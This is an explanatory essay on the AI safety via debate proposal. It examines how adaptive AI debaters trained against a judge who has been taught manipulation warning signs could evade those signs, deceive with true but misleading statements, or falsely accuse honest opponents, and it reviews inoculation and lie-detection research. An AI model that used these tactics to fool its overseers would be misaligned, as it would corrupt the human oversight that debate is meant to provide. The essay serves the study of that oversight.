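# How Adaptive Debaters Can Exploit the Warning Signs Taught to Judges

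## What is AI debate, and why teach its judges warning signs?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The verdict determines the reward used to train both systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers group it under scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

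The usual way to teach a model what people want is to show people its outputs and reward the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of the debate experiments they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, gives the example of a layperson who pays a physicist according to how good the answers look. A lazy or wrong answer can then earn as much as a right one. Debate adds a second physicist, who earns money by finding flaws in the first one's answers.

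### How the game works

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the whole exchange, and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries only to maximise its own probability of winning. In self-play, copies of one model take both sides, and training reinforces whatever behaviour wins. After training, the system can skip the debate and just give its opening answer.

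Because human time is limited, Irving and colleagues expect a second model, trained to predict human verdicts, to judge most of the training debates. If that model learns a good or bad habit from the human judges, the habit will affect far more debates than people read.

The rules do not force anyone to lie, and both debaters may defend the same answer, but experimenters tend to assign sides to measure whether honesty wins. The honest debater argues for the true answer and makes only true criticisms, while the dishonest debater argues for a false answer or makes false criticisms.

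The hope that honesty wins rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters raise the passport issue for the judge, who only has to follow one line of argument until neither side can add anything that would change the verdict. If the debaters can foresee which lines of argument lose, the one they choose is evidence about all the arguments they could have had.

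Complexity theory makes this hope more precise. If we replace the human with a fast algorithm $H$ that checks statements, $H$ can settle only easy questions on its own. If one system supplies a supporting argument $x$ for $H$ to check, the pair can settle questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, which make up the class NP. Adding an opposing system that replies with $y$ extends this to questions of the form $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

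Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes below some enormous number. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range, so her count for at least one half is false, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half, Bob again picks the part with a false count, and they continue until they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number to catch a lie, so Alice is safe only if she starts with the true count.

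Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. The judge in the theorem is limited but never makes a mistake, while the judge in their one experiment was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters saw the full image, each claimed a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels instead of six, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

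The judge there was frozen, so it did not change while the debaters searched through thousands of possible continuations for ones that would sway it. With random pixels, its errors had been spread more or less across all the digits. Under debate, the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so nobody could disprove an 8 by pointing to a blank spot. If so, the search found that gap without anyone describing it. The liar also did better with room to adapt. When it did not have to name its digit in advance, and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for it, the honest debater's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

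### Everything rests on the judge

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier whose effect depends on the judge. Judges who drop their biases when someone exposes them can reach answers they could not have reached alone, because the honest debater knows what to point out. But if a judge welcomes any statement that confirms a bias, the best strategy is to feed that bias, and debaters will learn to do so through training. If this is right, debate works with judges above some threshold of ability and fails with judges below it. Irving and Askell label the threshold "only intuition", and add that the region between success and failure could be very large, or that the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

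Nobody yet knows which side of it people are on. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges chose between two statements about unfamiliar technology. They were correct 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it, a real gain that still left them wrong more than 40% of the time. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. The debaters had not been trained against the judges, which made the test easier for the judges. When developers train a model against an AI judge, the model learns to fool it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that adding a debate opponent reduces the problem.

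High average accuracy would not be enough either, because a judge might err on only a small fraction of the questions people normally encounter, and trained debaters might steer most of their debates to those questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, treats this as an open weakness of debate. A debate that ends in an honest admission that the question is too hard does little harm, but Irving and colleagues warn that "successful lies could be disastrous".

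One response is to get better judges, an idea Irving and Askell borrow from forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Their skill came from particular methods and improved with practice, and even brief training in probability was still helping ordinary forecasters one to two years later. Irving and Askell hope a similar programme could find, train or assemble "superjudges", but they leave open what the training would consist of.

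### Practised liars and human tells

Irving and Askell want experiments on judges to ask, "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" The word "winning" matters because if debaters are chosen at random, honesty may win merely because most people are unpractised liars. Subject experts are a particular worry, since they may have spent their careers learning only to tell the truth. Irving and Askell would have debaters practise against each other and keep the ones who win, but they concede that a better lying strategy might still exist that no one has found.

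The OpenAI experiments support them. When asked an awkward question about physics, dishonest human debaters pretended not to understand it, asked a question of their own, and steered the exchange back to the strongest part of their case. Barnes and colleagues report that these free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The judges had no list of manipulative techniques to look for, so the result doesn't show what effect teaching them one would have had.

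Irving and Askell also want experiments free of "tells", the involuntary signs that give a human liar away, such as tone of voice, eye contact and the extra time it takes to make something up. In an informal game at OpenAI, two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. A judge could ruin the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, because the honest player could read them off the picture while the liar had to invent them. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the method, mentions that players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. An AI system may have no trouble inventing details quickly, so a game the honest player wins because the liar is slow is weak evidence about debates between AI systems. Showing judges a finished transcript removes some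 of these tells, though perhaps not all.

### Warning signs, and two ways around them

A warning sign is an observable feature of an argument's text that judges learn to treat as evidence of manipulation, and a taught judge is a person or model trained or instructed to do this. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI* proposes one way to find such signs: optimise AI systems to manipulate people, see which techniques they use, and learn to detect those techniques so that training stops rewarding them. People can also judge an expert's trustworthiness partly from surface features such as tone and confidence, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* research agenda includes the question of whether AI models give similar signals.

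Jargon and excess length are natural candidates for the list of warning signs. People tend to mistake specialised language for expertise and length for quality, even when the extra words add nothing. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that such techniques, taken together, moved judges who hadn't been taught the signs toward whichever side used them. Emotive language is a more tentative candidate. Irving and Askell guess that people judge calm, factual debates better than emotional ones, but acknowledge that the reverse could be true.

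Adaptive debaters cause the trouble because they change their arguments in response to how the judge decides. In an invented example, a town council asks whether its old footbridge can stay open over the winter. The true answer is no, because one of the steel rods holding up the deck has cracked. The judge is a councillor who knows no engineering and has learned three warning signs: jargon, emotive language and excess length.

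A clumsy dishonest debater defends the bridge by citing its "modal damping envelope", accuses the engineers of wanting to strand frail pensioners, and goes on for two pages. Because of the teaching, the councillor notices all three signs and rules against the debater.

If the dishonest debater trains against this councillor, then after enough defeats it writes only that the bridge passed its inspection in May, that the inspectors found no fault in the deck, and that forty people cross it every day. This argument is calm, short and free of technical terms. Each statement is true, but together they mislead because the inspectors never looked at the rods. Evasion means arguing for a false answer without showing the warning signs the judge knows. Something similar happens in adversarial training, where engineers train a model on known attacks and attackers look for others.

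The honest debater has more to explain. It says that the rod is "fracture-critical", meaning that nothing else will carry the load if it snaps. It adds that the May inspection covered only the deck, that a July photograph shows the crack, and that anyone on the bridge when the rod fails will end up in the river. The dishonest debater answers that its opponent has used a term the councillor cannot check, has tried to frighten her with drownings, and has buried her in text, and that she knows what those things mean. This is a false accusation, which is a claim that an honest opponent is using a manipulative technique or has made an error when it has not. The dishonest debater's description of the honest argument is roughly accurate, and only the charge of manipulation is false, but the honest debater needs still more words to rebut it.

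Judges cannot just ignore accusations, because debate depends on them. Irving and colleagues would tell the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the other player exposes. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, a debater should lose the whole debate if there is compelling evidence that they lied or made a misleading move. A debater can therefore win outright by making a false accusation that the judge believes.

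Both responses work because a sign can be correlated with dishonesty without being caused by it. A debater may use jargon to hide a gap in an argument, or because the subject is technical. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected? (2025)*, a study of deceptive writing across languages, notes that linguistic cues to deception vary considerably and generalize poorly across domains. The study covers ordinary texts, whose authors were not training against a judge.

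If a share $p_D$ of dishonest arguments and a share $p_H$ of honest ones contain jargon, then seeing jargon multiplies the odds of dishonesty by $p_D/p_H$. If the shares are 60% and 20%, the factor is 3, and a judge is right to be more suspicious of an argument with jargon. But if dishonest debaters learn to write plainly and their share drops to 5%, while the honest share stays at 20%, the factor falls to one quarter. Jargon is then evidence of honesty, and a judge who still counts it against a debater does worse than if they had never learned the sign.

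Honest debaters can adapt too, but how many of the warning signs they can avoid depends on the subject. Emotive wording is usually easy to cut. Technical terms are harder. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which the honest side can hardly avoid words the judge has never met. Length can be just as hard to reduce, since explaining a subtle equivocation takes more room than committing one. Barnes and colleagues had the same problem with ambiguity, which their dishonest debaters exploited by shifting between meanings of a phrase like "the iceberg's displacement". The researchers rejected the obvious remedy of ruling against whoever spoke ambiguously, because an honest debater explaining unfamiliar concepts in so few characters would inevitably say ambiguous things too.

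## Do people who know the warning signs judge better?

Teaching a judge the warning signs should help most at the start, before debaters have a reason to avoid them. Even then, the benefit is easy to overstate, because a judge can catch more lies either by getting better at telling honest arguments from dishonest ones or by calling more arguments dishonest, whoever makes them.

### Catching more lies without judging any better

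Signal detection theory, a method for analysing judgments that grew out of studies of wartime radar operators, separates discrimination from suspicion. It assumes that every argument leaves the judge with some impression of dishonesty. Dishonest arguments leave a stronger impression on average, but the impressions overlap, and the judge calls an argument dishonest when the impression passes a cut-off. The hit rate $H$ is the share of dishonest arguments she calls dishonest. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of honest arguments she calls dishonest by mistake. Her discrimination is

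$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

and her criterion, which shows where she puts the cut-off, is

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

$z$ turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.8)$ is about 0.84 and $z(0.2)$ is about −0.84. A judge who cannot tell honest from dishonest arguments at all has $d' = 0$. A negative $c$ means suspicion bias, and a positive $c$ means she tends to give debaters the benefit of the doubt.

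Suppose a judge reads 100 dishonest arguments and 100 honest ones. Before a course on warning signs, she calls 50 of the dishonest arguments and 20 of the honest ones dishonest. After the course, she calls 80 of the dishonest ones and 50 of the honest ones dishonest. She judges 130 of the 200 arguments correctly both times. Her $d'$, which measures how well she tells the two kinds apart, stays at 0.84, while $c$, which measures her reluctance to call an argument dishonest, falls from 0.42 to −0.42. A researcher who tested her only on dishonest arguments would think the course had worked very well. If nine arguments in ten were honest, the course would cut her accuracy from 77% to 53%.

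The effect of general suspicion depends on the form of the debate. When a judge chooses between two debaters, suspicion that falls equally on both cancels out. If she picks whichever side seems less dishonest, she is right with probability $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. In the example, this is about 72%, with or without the course. When one system proposes an answer and the other criticises it, the judge must accept or reject a single proposal, and general suspicion of proposals makes her reject more honest ones.

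### Judges who noticed the manipulation

The closest evidence from debates comes from judges who had not been taught the warning signs. Liu and colleagues built 68 debates from four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, the one readers of the story had suspected most. Each side presented facts, argued its case and then rebutted the other, and neither could invent evidence.

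Four debates, one for each story, contained no manipulation. To make the other 64, the researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal and left the other side's words alone. Each rewrite used one of four techniques:

- anchoring, where the debater keeps organising the case around the facts it opened with
- fallacies, such as a straw man or a false dilemma
- jargon
- verbosity

Half of the rewrites went to the side accusing the real culprit and half to the side accusing the innocent suspect, so the experiment separates being manipulative from being wrong.

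The analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate without seeing the original story and earned a small bonus for a correct verdict. The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the gap between the first speaker's win rate when it was the manipulator, 66.9%, and when its opponent was, 49.7%. But the first speaker won 70.8% of the debates without manipulation, so manipulating did not visibly help it, and the whole shift came from debates where the second speaker manipulated. That baseline is rough because only 72 people judged the unmanipulated debates.

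No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The estimates were 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for verbosity, each based on only 72 to 76 judges. There was no evidence that the techniques differed in strength. The verbose debaters also had an extra supporting reason to offer, so length alone may not explain their result.

The researchers had also filtered the debates, keeping a rewrite only if it swung at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulator and none the other way. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on an AI judge, and an unfiltered set might have had a smaller effect.

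After giving a verdict, each judge answered questions about whether either side had debated in a biased way. Judges reported bias in 55.2% of the manipulated debates and in 48.6% of the debates without manipulation. If we treat those as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, $d'$ is about 0.17, which is close to guessing. Only 30% of the judges in manipulated debates could identify the side that had used the technique, and 11% could name the technique.

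The 88 judges who identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the others did (48% of the time against 63%), but they were hardly any better at finding the culprit (right 52.3% of the time against 51.2%). Their resistance to the manipulation is therefore a weaker argument for teaching the signs than it seems.

The two results fit together because the manipulated side was often correct. Liu and colleagues do not split the comparison by which side was correct, but their totals allow a rough reconstruction. Suppose that, in each group of judges, the manipulated side was accusing the real culprit in half of the debates, as it was in the design as a whole. Then the judges who identified the manipulated side must have backed it about 50% of the time when it was right and 45% when it was wrong, compared with about 64% and 62% for the other judges. Recognition would have reduced support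 for the manipulated side by 17 points when it was accusing an innocent person and by 14 points when it was accusing the culprit. Nearly all of the extra resistance would therefore have been a reaction to style, regardless of whether the accusation was true.

This comparison is correlational, so it is limited evidence. Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and a judge who has just rejected a side may be more likely to call it biased. The people who noticed manipulation may also differ from the rest in other ways. They noticed it unprompted, so the result may not apply to people who have been taught to look for it.

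The experiment's closest measure of prior knowledge was each judge's rating of how familiar they were with the type of bias in their debate. Judges who reported more familiarity sided with the manipulator about as often as those who reported less (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.14). The 33 judges who correctly named the technique were right 39.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the others, but in so small a group the difference could easily be chance. These results don't support the idea that knowing the name of a trick protects people from it, though a self-rating is a poor substitute for a course of training.

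Speaking order mattered more than any of this. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The kind of evidence judges relied on may also have mattered. Those who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for those who gave other reasons, but the judges who cited physical evidence were mostly judging the two easier stories. In a story about a stolen necklace, the rates were 85% and 25%. In the easiest story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

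### Games that teach manipulation

Researchers have taught people the signs of manipulation in another field, online misinformation. Their method, inoculation, exposes people to weakened examples of manipulative techniques in the hope that they will resist stronger ones later. The best-known version is a browser game called *Bad News*, in which the player spends about 15 minutes running a fake-news operation and trying to gain followers without losing credibility. The player practises six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, trolling and discrediting opponents. Honest debaters also have to do the last of these. *Go Viral!* is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19.

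Early evaluations reported that players trusted fake news less after the game. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) used the raw data from five of these papers to check whether players also trusted true news less.

Players had rated each item from 1 to 7, so the researchers could treat every point on the scale as a cut-off and plot hit rates against false-alarm rates. The area under that curve, or AUC, measures discrimination without assuming bell curves. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. It equals the chance that a person rates a random true item above a random false one, counting ties as half, so it is a fair analogue of choosing between an honest and a dishonest debater.

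The table gives some of the results, with effects in standard deviations (0.2 is conventionally considered small). A positive effect on suspicion means people became more inclined to call everything false.

| Original experiment | People | AUC before and after | Effect on discrimination | Effect on suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, first survey (2019) | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
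| *Bad News*, controlled trial (2020) | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| *Tetris*, same trial | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| *Go Viral!*, controlled trial (2021) | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| *Tetris*, same trial | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

The 2019 survey shows better discrimination, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think the choice of headlines explains it. The two true headlines were about Donald Trump wanting a border wall and Britain preparing to leave the European Union. Players rated them 6.1 out of 7 on average before the game, and more suspicion was unlikely to make them doubt either one. The false headlines were invented, and players could not be sure about them.

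The 2020 trial used true tweets as obscure as the false ones, and the improvement nearly disappeared. After playing *Bad News*, people's chance of ranking a true item above a false one rose from 73% to 75%, a change too small to distinguish from noise. Their suspicion rose by about half a standard deviation. The original paper left this out because it did not report the ratings of the true tweets. In the *Go Viral!* trial, people did discriminate better after the game, but those who played *Tetris*, which teaches nothing about fake news, improved nearly as much.

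Independent experiments replicated both the original finding and the problem with it. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) had four teams of psychology students each run their own version of the 2020 trial, with 353 undergraduates in total and more true tweets than before. After participants played *Bad News*, their belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations, but their belief in true ones also fell by 0.51, and their ability to tell the two apart did not change.

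One experiment stood out because the game appeared to improve discrimination, by 0.45 standard deviations, among 1,002 people recruited through Indian universities. But everyone had rated one set of headlines before playing and another set afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the design with 150 people of Indian nationality and swapped the two sets for half of them. Discrimination did not improve, with an average AUC of 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Suspicion rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen a sample large enough to detect an effect of about 0.3, so they could have missed a very small benefit.

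Seabrooke and colleagues suggest some reasons why the lessons help so little. The game teaches people to spot fake news but hardly covers what true news looks like, and people need to know both to tell them apart. The signs it teaches may also appear in true news, since reputable newspapers publish polarised coverage too. And people may already rely on tacit knowledge that explicit rules don't improve. Participants in an earlier experiment mostly said they judged headlines by guessing or intuition, yet they did better than chance.

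### The dispute over inoculation

Supporters of inoculation have since replied with a reanalysis of 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). They found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious in general. If they are right, the objection that inoculation merely raises suspicion mostly disappears, at least for people judging news.

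The psychologist Tom Stafford finds this fairly persuasive but not decisive. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, he points out that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as fake items with unrealistically clear signs of being false, averaging their results would not remove it. He has no evidence that such a flaw exists.

Another large reanalysis found the opposite. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, pooled individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media-literacy training did not improve people's ability to tell true information from false, and made them more likely to call information false. Paying people for accurate answers did improve that ability, without making them more suspicious. A developer with a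 fixed budget for human judges might want to try paying for accuracy first.

Many researchers never measured how well people told credible information from misinformation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* brought together 42 studies, of which only 12 reported this. Its pooled result was favourable, but Seabrooke and colleagues note that in the studies it shares with the 2023 reanalysis, inoculation mostly made real news seem less credible.

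The effect sizes are less disputed than the argument about suspicion. Seabrooke and colleagues list the results of more than a dozen *Bad News* experiments. Every standardised effect they give for the game on discrimination is 0.20 or less, except the Indian result, which they failed to reproduce. The game does not turn ordinary readers into good judges, whether its true average effect is zero or slightly higher.

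The tests also favored trained players. In the 2020 trial, the researchers wrote every false tweet to display one of the six techniques in the game, with three tweets for each technique. A player who had learned the list perfectly could therefore have caught all of them, but a false argument in a debate may not display any technique the judge has learned.

Videos that teach one technique at a time may work better, though they were tested on a slightly different task. In *Development and validation of six inoculation videos that prebunk manipulation tactics*, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues showed 1,583 people either a control video or one about polarisation, conspiracy theories or fake experts. Each of the three teaching videos made people better at detecting the manipulative content it covered, and none changed how they saw non-manipulative content. Only the polarisation video significantly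 improved their ability to tell the two apart.

The results are encouraging if the aim is to recognise manipulation. But a debate judge also has to decide who is right, and in Liu and colleagues' detective debates, people who recognised the manipulation were barely more likely to reach the right verdict.

### Training people to detect lies

Psychologists have a longer record of training people to catch liars, with somewhat better results. There is room for improvement, since *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) cites an average accuracy of 54% across 206 studies, where guessing would give 50%.

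*Why do lie-catchers fail?* considers two explanations: people may rely on the wrong cues, or there may be few good cues to rely on. Training can correct a wrong cue, but if the valid ones are weak, even a perfectly taught judge will not do very well. One cue people use is apparent incompetence, which the paper reports has a correlation of 0.59 with being judged deceptive. This is worrying for debate because an honest debater who struggles to explain something difficult could easily seem incompetent.

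*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with an untrained control group. Training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, so the average trained person did better than roughly 63% of untrained people. In the 11 studies that reported accuracy on lies and truths separately, training improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and on truths by only 0.06.

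If lie-detection training had only made trainees more suspicious, they would have made more mistakes about people telling the truth, and on average they didn't. The training seems to make people better at telling lies from truth and also slightly more suspicious. In the earlier example, if the judge's hit rate rose from 50% to 60% while her false-alarm rate stayed at 20%, her $d'$ would rise from 0.84 to about 1.09, and her criterion would move slightly towards suspicion, from 0.42 to 0.29.

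When trainers taught cues to truthfulness instead of cues to deception, only accuracy on truths improved. This suggests that people learn the half of the task they practise. Seabrooke and colleagues make the same criticism of *Bad News*. The benefits in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* were larger when the training dealt with what people said. That is encouraging for debate, where a judge may have only a transcript.

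Training in facial cues has a weaker record. Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues, in *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, randomly assigned 90 people to a course on recognising fleeting facial expressions, a bogus course or no training. The people who took the real course were no better than the others at judging which speakers in a set of videos were lying.

Someone who taught human judges the signs of manipulation could therefore expect a small improvement at best if the lessons resembled *Bad News*, and perhaps a small to medium one if they resembled the better lie-detection courses. Neither estimate comes from teaching people warning signs and then having them judge debates between AI systems, and most of the benefit could disappear in the move from tweets and witnesses to long technical arguments. The estimates also describe opponents who didn't try to beat the training, for example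 by rewriting the fake tweets after seeing which ones players had learned to reject.

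## Can a dishonest debater win without showing the signs?

The people who wrote the fake tweets and told the lies in those experiments never found out what the trained judges had learned. But a dishonest debater in training gets a verdict after every debate and can adjust. There are good theoretical reasons to expect evasion to work when the signs are easy to avoid, and experiments with human liars mostly support this. None of the experiments below trained an AI debater against a judge who had learned a list of signs, so the evidence is indirect.

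### How the debater learns the list

The simplest way for a debater to learn the warning signs is from the course that teaches judges to spot manipulation. Whoever designs the course will probably publish it, and a model with access to it can predict what its judge will look for.

Keeping the list secret may only slow this down. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), a study of how people game automated decisions, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues warn that outsiders can often work out a secret rule from the decisions it leads to. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models a judge who does not publish her rule, so the people she judges have to estimate it from the data they can observe.

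The debater doesn't need to know that judges have a list of warning signs. If its arguments lose more often when they contain jargon, training will make it use less jargon. The debaters in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment found their judge's weaknesses in much the same way, by searching for moves that worked.

A liar can drop some signs very easily. Liu and colleagues made their manipulative arguments by rewriting plain ones, so a plain version of each false case already existed. Length is also easy to change. In a test on spam reviews, Hardt and colleagues assumed that spammers could freely change the number of words, but that removing web links would be costly because a spam message without its link may earn nothing. In interviews, liars often keep their stories short without any coaching. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* describes their strategy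 as "keep it simple", while people telling the truth tend to "tell it all". A judge who has learned to distrust long answers could therefore favor liars even before they adapt.

### What evasion does to the judge's accuracy

Suppose one of two debaters is lying, and the judge considers only whether each debater uses jargon. If just one does, she rules against that debater. If both do, or neither does, she tosses a coin. The liar uses jargon in a fraction $L$ of debates and the honest debater in a fraction $H$.

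Let $B$ be the share of debates in which both use it. The liar is then the only one using jargon in a share $L - B$ of debates, and the judge gets all of these right. The honest debater is the only one in a share $H - B$, and she gets all of these wrong. She gets half of the rest right, so

$$\text{accuracy} = (L - B) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - (L - B) - (H - B)\big] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{L - H}{2}$$

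$B$ cancels out, so the formula still holds when a technical topic pushes both debaters towards jargon at once.

With the rates from the earlier jargon example, $L = 0.60$ and $H = 0.20$, the judge is right 70% of the time. If the liar learns to write plainly and cuts $L$ to 0.05 while $H$ stays at 0.20, the judge's accuracy falls to 42.5%.

The judge now does worse than chance because she still follows a rule that no longer holds. If the debaters use jargon independently of each other, the liar will be the only one using it in about 4 of 100 debates, and the honest debater will be the only one in about 19. The judge rules against the jargon user in all 23 and is wrong in 19.

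A judge who knew the new rates would not make this mistake. She could ignore jargon and be right half the time, or reverse her rule and favour the debater who uses jargon when the other doesn't, and be right 57.5% of the time. But the liar could exploit the reversed rule too, by using jargon in every debate, which would cut her accuracy to 10%. If the liar can change its style without any disadvantage, ignoring the sign is the only rule it can't exploit.

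The liar would soon notice the original rule. At the starting rates, it wins 10% of the debates in which it uses jargon and 60% of those in which it doesn't. In twenty debates of each kind, that is about 2 wins with jargon and 12 without. The incentive stays the same as the liar improves, because each percentage point it cuts from $L$ raises its win rate by half a point. Once it uses no jargon at all, the judge is right 40% of the time.

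The model exaggerates the damage for a judge who also weighs the content of the arguments, because the sign decides fewer of her verdicts. Honest debaters may also adapt. If both sides cut their jargon to 5%, the judge's accuracy returns to 50%, and the sign is useless but no longer harmful.

### Rules that allow for gaming

Hardt and colleagues asked whether a judge can do better by expecting people to game her rule. Their game has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each input. Contestant sees the rule and may change his input from $x$ to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$. Jury scores a point if her decision is correct for the original input. In one of their examples, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If it used the number of books to choose pupils, parents could fill their attics with books that nobody reads.

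Contestant's payoff is $+1$ for acceptance and $-1$ for rejection, so Contestant will turn a rejection into an acceptance whenever the effort subtracts less than 2 from that payoff. Knowing this, Jury can adjust her rule. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a simple example in which everyone who scores 50 or more is qualified. If unqualified people can inflate their scores a little, Jury can raise the pass mark to 52 and still classify everyone correctly, but qualified people who score just over 50 then have to make an extra effort to pass.

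The main result in *Strategic Classification* covers what Hardt and colleagues call separable costs. Each input has one value as a starting point and another as a destination. The cost of changing one input into another is the destination's value minus the starting point's, or zero if that is negative. For these costs, an efficient algorithm can learn a rule whose accuracy against gaming is arbitrarily close to the best possible. For general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes finding the global optimum as computationally intractable.

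This helps a judge only if the best achievable accuracy is high. If a liar can remove the jargon from any argument at a cost below 2, every rule that accepts plain arguments will accept every liar, and the judge has no stricter pass mark to move to. Hardt and colleagues beat a standard classifier on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, even with only a little gaming. But they simulated the gaming, using costs they chose themselves.

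In economics, *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies a related problem, in which people differ in how easily they can game a signal. It distinguishes a person's gaming ability from their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it. As the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. If this carries over to debate, larger rewards for winning would make a plain style weaker evidence that a debater is honest and stronger evidence that it has learned to write plainly.

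In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), the same economists recommend that a decision-maker commit in advance to relying on such data less than would seem best once the data has arrived. The jargon model shows why. Suppose the liar pays a price for changing its style, as a model in training often does when developers penalise it for drifting from its original behaviour. Let a cut of $d$ in $L$ cost $d^2/2$, where a win is worth 1. If the judge applies her jargon rule in a share $w$ of debates and tosses a coin in the rest, the liar gains

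$$\frac{wd}{2} - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

which is largest when $d = w/2$.

A judge who always applies the rule ($w = 1$) reduces the liar's use of jargon from 0.60 to 0.10 and is right 45% of the time. A judge who applies it in only 40% of debates reduces the liar's use of jargon to 0.40 and is right 54% of the time, the best she can do. This policy is hard to stick to because, with the liar at 0.40, jargon is again evidence of dishonesty, and she could be right 60% of the time by always applying the rule until the liar adapted.

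The easier a sign is for a debater to change, the less weight the judge should give it. If changing it takes a tenth of the effort, the best weight $w$ is 0.04. A course that teaches judges to act whenever they spot jargon encourages them to give a lot of weight to a sign that is easy to change.

### Liars who knew the criteria

Psychologists have tested what happens when human liars are told what the judge is looking for. Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA), developed from work on child witnesses, is a method for assessing whether a statement comes from real experience. *Verbal Lie Detection* says that all 19 of its criteria are signs of truthfulness. A liar therefore has to add them to a statement, which ought to be harder than cutting out jargon.

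Vrij, Kneller and Mann (2000), in *The effect of informing liars about Criteria‐Based Content Analysis*, divided 45 people into three groups. One group watched a video and described it truthfully. The other two had only an outline of the video and pretended to have seen it, and one of these groups learned about CBCA first. The informed liars scored about as high as the truth tellers and significantly higher than the uninformed liars. A British CBCA expert judged most of the informed liars to be truthful.

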